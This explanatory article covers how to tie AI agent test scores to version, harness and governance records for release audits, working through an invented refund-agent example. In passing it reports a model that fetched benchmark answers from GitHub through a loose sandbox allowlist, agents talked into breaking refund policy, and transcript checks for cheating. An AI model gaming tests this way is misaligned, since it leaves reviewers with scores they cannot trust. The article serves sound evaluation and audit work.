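# Linking AI agent evaluation results to governance metadata and release audit

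## Why a test score alone cannot support a release

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools, memory and control code that let it act over many steps. It can look up an order, change a booking or pay out money, whereas a plain chatbot can only write about doing so. Companies test and score agents before letting customers use them. Linking a score to governance metadata means storing it with the facts a later reader needs before acting on it: which version of the agent was tested, who ran the test and by what rules, what use the company intended, and who is responsible for that use. In a release audit, someone who did not produce those facts checks them.

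The team that built the agent has to decide whether to release it. An internal reviewer, usually from risk or compliance, has to judge the team's case without having watched the tests. An outside auditor may arrive a year later, perhaps after a complaint, and can work only from what the company kept. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, also counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Buyers sometimes nearly lose the right to examine a system themselves. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI platform whose terms forbade any "test or review" of the system, before last-minute negotiations removed the clause.

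### How a harness tests an agent

A harness is the software that runs an agent on test tasks, records what it does and scores it. For a customer-service agent, the harness typically sets up a copy of the shop's systems with made-up orders and has a second language model play the customer. The agent replies and calls its tools until the conversation ends or reaches a limit. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how to grade an agent handling a frustrated customer's refund. Code checks that the refund went through, that the agent called the identity verification tool, and that the amount did not exceed 100. A language model reads the conversation and judges more subjective matters, such as whether the agent explained the resolution clearly.

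A transcript is the step-by-step log of one test attempt, including messages, tool calls and tool results. Reading only its last line can be misleading. In an example from Anthropic, an agent finishes with "Your flight has been booked", but the only way to confirm this is to check the database for the reservation. An agent can also reach the right final state by the wrong route. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends software that searches transcripts for cheating and other measurement faults. People need this help because there can be a lot to read; *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long.

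Researchers have no settled term for the software around the model, which causes confusion. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that they call it a "scaffold", a "harness" or even an "agent". In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "harness" to mean the agent's own control code, which is part of what is being tested. An auditor who reads that two agents "used the same harness" should check what the writer meant by the term.

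### A refund agent with two good numbers

In an invented example, an online shop has built a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, and wants to release version 1.4. In testing, the agent completes 470 of 500 ordinary tasks (94%), such as handling a late parcel or a jumper in the wrong size. In another 300 conversations, a simulated customer tries to get an unauthorised refund and never succeeds.

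A manager might well release the agent on those numbers. Some of the doubt about them is sampling error. If the 300 attempts were a fair and independent sample of what dishonest customers will try, an agent that gives in 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. More attempts would reduce that doubt. But *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that more tasks do not always make an evaluation more reliable, and it recommends first settling what the result is supposed to mean. Most of what the shop's reviewer needs to know is about what the result means, and more conversations would not supply it.

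"Version 1.4" is a label the team chose, and it may or may not identify the exact model and instructions, both of which matter a good deal. Zhang and colleagues report that one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks with one piece of control code around it and 55.4% with another. If the shop rents the model from a provider, the model can also change without the shop's involvement. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, recall an old case in which GPT-4's accuracy on a test of identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months, while the product's name stayed the same.

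A test score also depends on the tools the agent was given and on which actions the harness counted. Suppose the test copy of the refund tool rejected every payment above 50 euros, and the live one does not. Some of the 300 attempts may then have failed only because the tool blocked them, so they should not count in the agent's favor. Or suppose the harness counted only refunds, while the agent could also hand out store credit. The score would then miss any store credit the agent gave improperly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counted improper credits and upgrades along with refunds in an airline customer-service benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had about the same headline score, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy roughly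 four times as often.

Who ran the test matters even when everyone is honest. A team that can see the test tasks will tend to adjust the agent's instructions until the score rises, and after enough rounds the 94% measures performance on those 500 tasks and little else. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a joint effort of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to tune on one set of tasks and report on another, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". Independent review also helps. Ho and colleagues explain that current rules for high-impact AI in US federal agencies require testing before deployment and an independent reviewer within the agency who looks for gaps in the impact assessment.

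The team may also have left out runs without reporting them. Say the harness started 540 ordinary tasks and the team discarded 40 that timed out. If the agent was too slow, those runs count as failures and the proper figure is 470 of 540, or 87%. If a test server crashed, leaving them out is reasonable. The reviewer can accept either treatment, provided someone recorded what happened. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), for example, discloses that one agent was excluded after log analysis revealed that leaked data had invalidated its results.

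A reader also can't tell from "94%" whether the score was good enough. The figure doesn't show whether the shop set a pass mark beforehand or decided the score was acceptable after seeing it, or how many tries the agent got at each task. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of several tries succeeds from the chance that all of them do. A customer with a late parcel is unlikely to want three tries, but the shop's harness may have allowed three and counted a task as passed if any of them worked. In that case, assuming equally hard tasks and independent tries, an agent that scores 94% succeeds on a single try only about 61% of the time and gets all three right about 23% of the time.

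The 30 failures are as open to doubt as the 470 passes, so the shop's agent could just as easily be better than its score as worse. In the airline benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: ambiguous instructions, answer keys that contradicted the airline's own policy, and database and grading errors. Leaving those tasks out raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

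Version 1.5 will follow next month, perhaps with only a new greeting. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, that changes to prompts, models or interfaces can affect behaviour that people had already accepted, so an edit's small size is weak evidence that it is safe. But rerunning all 800 tests after every small edit is expensive. Deciding whether any of version 1.4's test results still apply to version 1.5 requires knowing exactly what changed, and that requires a proper record of version 1.4.

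### Result, evidence and decision

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "evaluation" for several things. A *result* is what happened, for example, that a certain agent completed 470 of 500 tasks on a certain day. *Evidence* is a result that someone has tied to a claim about a particular candidate, meaning the exact version up for release, with its intended use and setting. The shop's zero out of 300 may be good evidence that version 1.4 resists refund fraud in English web chat, but the same result is hardly evidence that it would do so in a Polish telephone service, which the harness did not test.

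A *decision* is what someone did with the evidence. The invented shop's head of customer service might release version 1.4 even though it missed a 95% pass mark, reasoning that the old system was worse. An auditor could accept every number and still think the release was a mistake. People also make the reverse mistake of treating an old decision as evidence. "It passed review last year" describes what the reviewers decided. It may be a reason to look up what they saw, but it adds no evidence beyond the tests they relied on.

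*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), an open specification proposed by a researcher at the evaluation company ProofAgent.ai and the University of Chicago, makes similar distinctions in different terms. It uses "evidence" to mean the observation itself, such as the receipt of a tool call, and the claim and its proof come afterwards. It also separates attempted attacks from successful ones, which bears directly on the 300 attempts. A malicious message in a transcript shows that someone tried an attack, but only something the agent did, such as calling the refund tool, can show that the attack worked. Nor does the specification allow a score threshold to decide a release. A language-model judge's opinion alone can send an agent to human review but cannot block it automatically. Bousetouane acknowledges that some harms, such as a fabricated clinical fact, can be detected only by judging meaning,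 so those cases have to wait for a person.

### Digests and signatures

A digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can tie a test result to the exact file tested. A common method, SHA-256, produces a digest usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is one line of text or a model of many gigabytes. The same file always yields the same digest, but changing even a comma yields a very different one. The method was also designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same digest. If the shop stores the digest of version 1.4's instruction file with the test result, a reviewer can later compute the digest of the live file and compare the two. If they match, the instructions are the same. If they differ, the reviewer knows that something changed, but not whether it was a typo or a new refund policy. A shop that rents its model over the internet never holds the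 model's file, so it cannot compute the model's digest.

A digest doesn't show who computed it, so anyone able to alter a test record can also replace its digest with one computed from the altered version. A digital signature addresses this with two linked keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. Signing software combines the private key with the record's digest to make the signature. Checking software then uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the record. The check fails if even one character of the record has changed since signing, or if a different private key made the signature. A valid signature on a test result (the core of what engineers call an attestation) shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact record. The reader still has to find out whose key it is and trust that person to have kept it secret.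 The signature also doesn't show that the result is true, because a tester can sign a false one.

### Where the practice comes from

These concerns predate AI agents. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and set out its intended uses and its test results for different groups and conditions. Model cards are now dated in that they describe only a model, while the shop's reviewer is asking about a model combined with a refund tool and a page of instructions that someone may have edited recently.

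The digests and signatures come from software engineering, where they were meant to guard against tampering. A program passes through many people and machines between its source code and its users, and in-toto, a framework from 2019, requires a signed statement at each step listing which files went in and which came out. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in early 2026 attackers used a compromised component to publish a doctored release of LiteLLM, a widely used AI library, which stole passwords and keys from the machines that ran it. They also argue that these methods fit AI badly. Engineers can often rebuild an ordinary program from its source and compare digests, but they cannot retrain a model and get the same file bit for bit, so a matching digest does not show that the model came from the training process its makers describe.

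The idea that someone other than the builders should review the documents before release comes from internal audit. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues adapted it for AI in 2020, drawing on industries such as aerospace and finance. Government guidance has since become more specific about what the documents should contain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now advises evaluators to keep full logs, to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all the settings, and to mark which runs were for debugging and which were final. Its July 2026 guidance formally excludes tests of agents, though the network says many of the same practices apply to them.

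## What an evaluation record contains

An evaluation record is a test result stored with the data needed to interpret it, such as source, versions, settings and scoring rule. Advice to keep logs and note versions doesn't specify where each item should go or what to call it. The invented shop could write its record as a page of prose that a patient reviewer could work from, but software could not check it or compare it with anyone else's. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a common layout for such records, called a schema, and run a public database of results that follow it. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models, with results that had come in 31 different formats. The project belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a research community of more than 500 people.

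### The two scores of LLaMA 65B

Missing context caused well-known confusion in 2023 over scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Meta's language model LLaMA 65B scored far lower on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports the model's scores from three different programs for running the test. Stanford's HELM gave 63.7%, and MMLU's original code gave 63.6%. The leaderboard used the harness from the research group EleutherAI, which gave 48.8%.

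All three programs used the same questions, with small differences in wording. EleutherAI's harness, for instance, left out an opening line that named the topic. The programs differed more in how they scored the answers. The original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model gave some other word a higher probability. HELM had the model generate text and gave credit only if it produced the correct letter. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it. The choice affected the ranking too. LLaMA 65B scored 6.6 points higher than Falcon 40B under HELM and 3.9 points lower under EleutherAI's harness.

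Each number was correct for its method, but "48.8% on MMLU" didn't specify the method. Adding the harness's name would have helped only for a while, because EleutherAI's contributors soon changed the code to match the original implementation. Two results from "the EleutherAI harness" can therefore come from different scoring rules, so Hugging Face also gives the exact revision of each program. Batzner and colleagues would store the two LLaMA scores as separate, equally valid records, each with the harness that produced it.

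### The five blocks of the schema

Each record is a single document in JSON, a plain-text format made up of named fields. The schema groups the fields into five blocks: source, model, configuration, results and, optionally, the individual test attempts.

The source block records who produced the result and how it reached the database. One field shows whether the score was copied from a paper or leaderboard or came directly from a test run. Another, `evaluator_relationship`, separates first-party results, where the model's developer ran the test, from third-party results, where an independent party did. This distinction matters to readers because a developer has more reason than an outsider to publish the better of two runs.

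That field fits agents badly because it concerns the model. The refund shop rents its model from another company, but it built the agent it is testing. If it chose `third_party` because it didn't develop the model, a reader would mistake a self-test for an outside one. The shop should choose `first_party` and name the model's developer separately. The field is confusing even for plain models. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, which collects comments on the schema up to July 2026, lists the field's meaning as an open issue. One contributor asked why it ignores the tester's relationship to whoever made the test tasks. The field also causes problems when websites republish other people's scores. A proposed fix would base it on whoever originally ran the test and name the website separately.

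The model block holds the model's name, its developer, and the online service or local software that ran it, since the same model can behave differently on different hosts. The configuration block holds the settings. For any language model, these include the temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and the maximum answer length. For an agent, they also include its tools, its time and message limits, the isolated environment it ran in, and the number of attempts. Developers change such settings between reports. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 answers when it reported one model's score on the AIME mathematics test, and over 8 for a later model.

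The results block also records whether a lower score is better, along with the score's range and type. A score of 0.31 is poor on a coding test but may be good on a test of how often a model writes something toxic. The name of a metric can also be ambiguous. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values being better. Batzner and colleagues show that the same Llama-2-7B predictions on the same text give a perplexity of 5.47 if one averages over tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and 8.79 if one averages over words.

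A companion file records each attempt on its own line. For a simple question, the line contains the model's answer. For an agent, the schema requires the whole sequence of messages, not just the final answer. Each tool call appears inside the message in which the agent made it, and the tool's reply follows. A reviewer can therefore check whether the refund agent called the refund tool, for what amount, and what the tool returned. The main record stores the companion file's digest and line count, so if someone later deletes a conversation, the file will no longer match the record.

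Each line can also include a digest of the test question, which lets readers check whether two results are for the same question. Batzner and colleagues reran a benchmark in which a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. The official results and the rerun each had 1,000 examples, numbered identically, but none of the examples were the same. A newer version of a common data-handling library had put the rows in a different order, so the same random seed picked different products. Anyone who matched the results by number would have compared answers to unrelated questions.

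### A record for the refund agent

The shortened record below covers the invented shop's 300 fraud attempts. Its names, dates and digests are made up, and the digests are truncated.

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "refund-fraud/model-x/1781254800",
  "evaluation_timestamp": "1781082000",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1781254800",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
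    "source_organization_name": "Example Shop",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3.87"},
  "model_info": {
    "name": "Model X",
    "id": "example-lab/model-x",
    "developer": "Example Lab",
    "inference_platform": "example-lab",
    "additional_details": {
      "agent_version": "1.4",
      "instructions_sha256": "9f2c..."
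    }
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "refund-fraud",
    "source_data": {
      "dataset_name": "refund-fraud-300",
      "source_type": "other"
    },
    "metric_config": {
      "evaluation_description": "Share of chats with an unauthorised refund",
      "lower_is_better": true,
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": {
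      "score": 0.0,
      "uncertainty": {"num_samples": 300}
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {
        "temperature": null,
        "max_tokens": 2048,
        "agentic_eval_config": {
          "available_tools": [
            {"name": "look_up_order"},
            {"name": "verify_identity"},
            {"name": "issue_refund", "parameters": {"limit_eur": 50}}
          ]
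        },
        "eval_limits": {"message_limit": 40},
        "max_attempts": 1
      }
    }
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {
    "format": "jsonl",
    "file_path": "refund-fraud_samples.jsonl",
    "hash_algorithm": "sha256",
    "checksum": "4b1e...",
    "total_rows": 300
  }
}
```

A score of 0.0 is the best possible result here, because lower is better. The description mentions only refunds, so a careful reader can see that the harness did not count store credit. The reader can also see the 50-euro limit on the refund tool and ask whether the live tool has it. The `null` beside the temperature means nobody at the shop recorded the value.

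The two long numbers near the top are dates, in seconds since 1970. The shop ran the test on 10 June 2026 and created the record on 12 June. The schema requires only the creation date, so a record created today from a two-year-old test could pass validation with no sign of the test's age. Anyone using the schema for releases should require the test date as well. The agent's own version number had to go under "additional details" because the schema has no top-level field for an agent. This record also doesn't contain a pass mark or the name of anyone who answers for the release, which belong in the governance metadata.

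Under the rules that Batzner and colleagues propose, nobody edits a record once the database has accepted it. If the shop later found that the harness had misgraded four of the 300 conversations, it would add a corrected record, and a note on the old record would point to the new one. Anyone checking the release could still see the numbers the manager had at the time.

### What Inspect and other harnesses log

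Software can record most of this automatically. Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log for each run. According to Batzner and colleagues, the log holds the task, the dataset, the model, the software package versions, the settings, the steps of the test plan, the scores, the start time and a trace of every attempt. Their converter turns the log into a record that includes the available tools, the limits, the isolated environment and the retry settings. For each attempt, the record also includes the number of tokens, the timing, the reason the attempt stopped and any error messages. The converter can sometimes identify the model more precisely. If the team asked for "gpt-4o-mini", details returned with the answers may show that the service supplied the version dated 18 July 2024.

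Some of the converter's labels are guesses. For example, it labels an attempt as agentic only if the conversation contains messages from a tool. If a fraudster asks the refund agent for money and the agent declines without looking anything up, the converter records the attempt as an ordinary conversation. A reviewer who filters for agentic attempts will then miss some of the agent's best refusals.

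Other harnesses record less or spread the record across more files. HELM splits a run across at least four files, and its converter produces only single-turn records. EleutherAI's harness saves individual answers, in separate files, only if sample logging is on. Without them, a team has only the average and can't check it. The log contents listed for Inspect don't include the tester's relationship to the developer or the company's intended use, so a person has to add both.

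### How much of this do people publish?

Evaluation records contain very little, to judge by a large audit of public results in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reviewed 52 papers to work out what an evaluation report should include, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about what they need. They then combined the Every Eval Ever records with machine-written descriptions of the benchmarks and used software to check which fields had values. The audit covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results. (The paper's abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, but its body gives 101,955 and 12. The body is probably right, because the EvalEval Coalition gives the same total of results for its June 2026 snapshot and the paper quotes twelve differently labelled interviewees.) The similarly named *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas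 and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate disclosure format that also aims to help organisations meet new governance requirements.

In the audit, 96.5% of reported combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one basic field needed to repeat the test. An ordinary benchmark has only two such fields, the temperature and the maximum answer length. Agent benchmarks also need the harness, the test plan and the limits, and the test plan and limits were missing every time. Among 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and developers filled in none.

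Reuel and colleagues also scored how fully people had documented each benchmark, including its purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. The median was 10.7%, equivalent to three of 28 fields. This probably understates how well the benchmarks are documented, because the software could draw on a matching machine-written description for only 211 of the 635. The makers of the others may have documented them well in a PDF.

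Outside checks are rare: only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups, or 51.9%. Those groups are a small, non-random sample, and the threshold, as the paper acknowledges, ignores chance, so the result doesn't show that half of all published scores are unreliable. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right, two runs will differ by more than five points over 40% of the time. Chance can't explain a gap like LLaMA's, but someone who sees only one score can't tell whether a second test would reveal a gap that chance could explain.

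The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the audit's live website, now covers 134,652 combinations, of which 78% leave at least one setup item undisclosed. This is better than earlier figures, but reporting may not have improved, because the collection has more than doubled and the items checked have changed. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* now lists the harness version, the test set and the number of attempts among them. The basic finding has other support. In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) audited 55 papers on systems built from several language-model steps and found that 75% lacked the controls on randomness needed to repeat a run, and 61% lacked the logs of intermediate steps.

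### Do private release tests have the same gaps?

The audit covers only published results, so the 96.5% figure should not be applied to a company's own tests. A field may be missing from a public record because someone copied the score from a leaderboard that never displayed it. Inspect records both the plan and the limits in its logs, and the converter keeps them, yet no agent result in the audit had either. For teams that used Inspect, the information existed but was lost before publication. The shop's reviewer can ask for the log itself. Some software projects already intend to store their own results in this form. For example, a proposal at Drupal, which makes open-source website software, would build on the Every Eval Ever schema.

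The scarcity of independent results applies much better to the shop's case, and is likely to be worse for private evaluations. The shop wrote the 300 fraud attempts, ran them and graded them, and no other organisation has any reason to repeat the exercise. Users noticed the LLaMA discrepancy because two public numbers differed. If the shop's harness has a similar quirk, nobody will have a second number to compare against unless the shop pays someone to produce one.

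### Permissive and strict schemas

Every Eval Ever has few required fields, and contributors may leave the rest blank. Batzner and colleagues say this is because a stricter standard would exclude many existing results. Reuel and colleagues also accept partly filled cards, but because they worry that people won't use the format otherwise. Earlier documentation schemes had long forms that people mostly didn't fill in. If Every Eval Ever had accepted only results with all the basic fields in the audit, 1,763 of the 50,461 combinations would have remained, and nobody could have measured how poor the reporting was. Leshem Choshen, one of the project's leaders, makes a similar case in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*: "Once you have everything in one place, the discrepancies will come to light."

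The objection is that a record can be valid and still nearly useless. The refund record would pass with only a score and a few names, even if it had no settings, test date or transcripts. Readers would then have to work out what its author left out. In the EvalEval Coalition's review, one contributor complained of having to guess which entries were averages over several benchmarks, because they looked like single results. Others wanted fixed formats and a compulsory field for how the model was deployed. Pattnayak and Bhatia also favour strict requirements, and specify a minimum set of files that anyone reporting a result should supply.

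A compulsory field guarantees only that people enter something. Version 0.2.2 requires the harness name, and contributors who had used no standard harness entered many different values. Strict rules improve reliability only if someone checks the entries or software fills them in directly from the log.

Much of the disagreement comes from the records serving different purposes. A public database can't make outsiders rerun a test from 2023, so it has to choose between a partial record and none. The shop's reviewer has only one agent to consider and an in-house team that can rerun the test. The shop could therefore use the permissive format but refuse any record without a test date, a harness version, a list of tools and transcripts. It could make an exception for older or outside results, keeping them on file with their gaps marked, and the reviewer could decide whether a gap is serious enough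 to hold the release.

### Why an unknown value must stay unknown

Whether the rules are strict or loose, the worst way to deal with a missing value is to let software fill in a plausible one. Suppose the shop's form had put 0 for the temperature instead of `null`. At a temperature of 0, a model normally picks its most likely words every time, so an auditor would expect a rerun to give almost the same conversations. Batzner and colleagues reran a test of factual knowledge at a temperature of 1, and only about 92% of the individual scores matched the official ones. An auditor who believed the false 0 might look for days for the cause of a similar mismatch.

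Missing scores are even more dangerous. When the project's converter for EleutherAI's harness finds no numerical score for an answer, it enters 0.0 and marks the answer incorrect. On a knowledge test, this counts a grading failure as a wrong answer, which is unfair to the model but cautious. On the refund test, lower scores are better, so if the shop's software used the same rule and the grader crashed in 20 of the 300 conversations, each of those 20 would get a perfect score for resisting fraud. The headline score comes from a different file, so a reader who recalculated the average from the individual attempts might also get a different result without knowing why.

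A score of zero can be misleading even when the software works as designed. In official HELM results for a small model called Pythia, every answer to one reasoning test was blank and scored zero. The model had written answers, but each began with a line break, which the harness treated as a signal to stop, so it removed all the text before grading. In the rerun, which kept the answers, the scores were low but above zero.

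Batzner and colleagues, who wrote the schema, tell contributors to leave out an unknown setting and record that it is absent. But version 0.2.0 of the schema lists a default of 1 for the maximum number of attempts, so some software might read a blank as a single try when the harness had allowed three. Numeric fields also usually can't hold the word "unknown", as text fields can. As of July 2026, the EvalEval Coalition had not decided whether one rule should cover both types of field.

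A blank also doesn't show why a value is missing. The setting may not apply to this model, nobody may have recorded it, or the company may be withholding it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil the test, and the exact wording of the shop's 300 fraud attempts would qualify. The shop should record which reason applies, because the reviewer's next step depends on it. The reviewer can ask to see a withheld value in confidence, but if nobody recorded the value, the shop may have to run the test again.

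## Which agent was tested, and in what environment

Rerunning a test helps only if the shop can rebuild the same agent and environment, and the label "version 1.4" does not identify either one well. In the invented refund example, that label covers seven parts that can change separately: the model, its instructions, the control code, the tools, the memory, the documents the agent can search, and the safeguards that screen its messages. The result also depends on four parts of the test: the sandbox (an isolated copy of the shop's systems), its network access, the test tasks, and the model that acts as judge.

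If the shop holds the file for a part, it can use the file's digest to identify the exact version tested. If another company holds the file, the shop has only a name and that company's statement of what the name covers. A few parts aren't files, and for those the shop can only record what it observed at the time.

| Part | In the invented refund example | How the shop can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Model X, rented from Example Lab | Name only (digest if the shop ran its own copy) |
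| System instructions | Rules on refunds and tone | Digest |
| Control code | The program linking the model to its tools | Digest, including the libraries it uses |
| Tool definitions | Three tools and the 50-euro limit | Digest; an outside service behind a tool, name only |
| Memory | Notes on earlier chats | Digest of a saved copy |
| Retrieval data | Returns policy and product pages | Digest of a saved copy |
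| Safeguards | The shop's fraud filter and Example Lab's filters | Digest for the shop's own; for the lab's, a name at best |
| Sandbox image | The file from which the harness builds the sandbox | Digest |
| Network access | The outside addresses the agent can reach | Not at all; digest for the settings file only |
| Test set | 500 ordinary tasks and 300 fraud attempts | Digest |
| Judge model | The model that grades explanations | Name only; digest for its grading instructions |

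A digest is more useful for the instructions than for a model the shop runs itself. If the instructions have changed, the reviewer can open both files and read the difference. Opening the model's files would not help, because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody can infer a trained model's behaviour by inspecting it.

An agent's memory changes with use. Unless the harness restores the same saved copy of it before each attempt, the agent may face the last of the 300 fraudsters with notes on the other 299. The live agent will also become less like the tested one as it adds notes.

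The shop should also list the embedding model used to search its documents, which is easy to forget. Software cuts the documents into passages, and this separate model turns each passage into numbers so that a search can match by meaning. If the shop changes the embedding model, a search of the same policy pages can return different passages for the same question. Cesarano and Monperrus describe this as an undeclared coupling, which ordinary dependency software does not track. Another such coupling is a prompt that relies on a model formatting its output in a certain way.

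### What bills of materials cover

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a program's components, with their versions, suppliers and often digests. It is mainly useful in emergencies. After the LiteLLM attack, for example, a company with these inventories could search them for the bad release instead of asking every team whether they used it. The two common formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP.

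CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. An AI bill of materials can name a model, its training data and its licence, and describe its intended use and limitations. These lists get long, so people need software to produce them. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects and found that the projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which led to 11,508 packages in all.

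For the refund agent, such a list would cover the control code and its libraries well, but the agent's setup on the day of the test much less well. The shop could enter the agent's instructions as an ordinary file and Model X as an outside service, but those versions of the formats have no dedicated place for the refund limit, the contents of the memory, whether the fraud filter was on, or whether the sandbox could reach the internet. The shop could put these in free-form fields, but another company would probably name the fields differently, so software couldn't compare the two lists.

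### The same name for a changed model

Providers often sell a model under a short name, or alias, that they can point at a newer snapshot at any time. Many also offer a dated name for a snapshot they promise not to change. The shop should request the dated name and record whichever name the service returns. Cesarano and Monperrus note that when GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell, users had no earlier version to return to and no public changelog.

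A dated model name depends on the provider's promise not to change the model, and that promise usually doesn't cover the infrastructure that serves it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that intermittently worsened Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. At first, the company found users' complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A shop that tested its agent in those weeks might have recorded the right model name but measured a worse agent than its customers would get in October.

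The shop could ask the model the same few questions before each test and compare the scores over time. A large drop would show that something had changed, though not what, while a small drop would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### The same weights on different hosts

A model's weights are its learned numbers. Several companies may host the same openly available weights, but Batzner and colleagues warn that results can differ between providers or versions of the serving software. One common reason is that a host stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The compressed copy is a different file with its own digest, even if the host sells it under the original name.

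There is little evidence on how large this effect is. The reruns by Batzner and colleagues covered three models and fourteen benchmarks, but they didn't compare one commercial host with another. Some small disagreements remained after they had explained the large ones, and they caution that the cause can't always be determined from a record when details of the serving setup are missing. One such detail, the hosting platform, is unknown or left out in 98% of the rows in their database.

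### Tools that read the live web

If the refund agent can open a courier's tracking page, that page will have changed by the time anyone repeats the test. The shop could save pages beforehand and have the harness serve them, which makes the test repeatable but fails whenever the agent requests a page that nobody saved. Alternatively, the shop could let the agent use the live web and keep a copy of everything the tool returned. A reviewer couldn't rerun that test exactly, but could see what the agent saw.

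Live access can also change what a test measures. ComplexDiscovery reports that in one evaluation, the sandbox's allowlist (the list of sites it lets through) was too permissive and allowed Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 to fetch the benchmark's answers from the code-hosting site GitHub. A high score under those conditions may mostly reflect skill at finding the answers, so the shop's parts list should include the allowlist and a log of the addresses the agent contacted.

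### Safeguards that switch models

In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 is available to a few vetted partners with some safeguards lifted, while Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers, programs that screen for risky topics. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, for instance, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. A score for "Fable 5" may therefore include answers from Opus 4.8.

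*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent testers dealt with flagged requests to Fable 5. Anthropic's apps switched models automatically when a request was flagged, and its coding tool noted the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. In the programming interface that most testers used, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the tester had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI published scores both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures moved it from second place to 94th.

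If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 supplied the correct answers to about 38% of the questions. Which score applies to a customer depends on whether that customer has the fallback on. Neither score measures Fable 5's underlying scientific ability, because a refusal doesn't show that the model would have got the question wrong. The overall Vals index hardly moved (75.14% against 74.92%), so someone who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

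Testers can distinguish refusal from inability if the service notifies them when a safeguard is applied. One of Fable 5's safeguards, which limited help with developing frontier language models, initially gave no such notice. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), these limits "will not be visible to the user" and would reduce the model's effectiveness without switching to another model. A tester would have seen poor work and had no way to know that the model could do better. After researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason.

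That change came within days of the launch, and the name "Fable 5" stayed the same. Anthropic also kept the name when it later redeployed the model with a new classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. A coding score from the launch may not hold for the redeployed version, but a list giving only the model's name would not distinguish the two.

If Example Lab sent suspicious conversations to a cheaper model, the invented shop's 300 fraud attempts would be the conversations most likely to cause the switch. The shop might believe it had tested Model X's resistance to fraud when it had mostly tested the cheaper model's. For each attempt, the harness should log which model answered and whether a safeguard was triggered.

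### Testing with safeguards off

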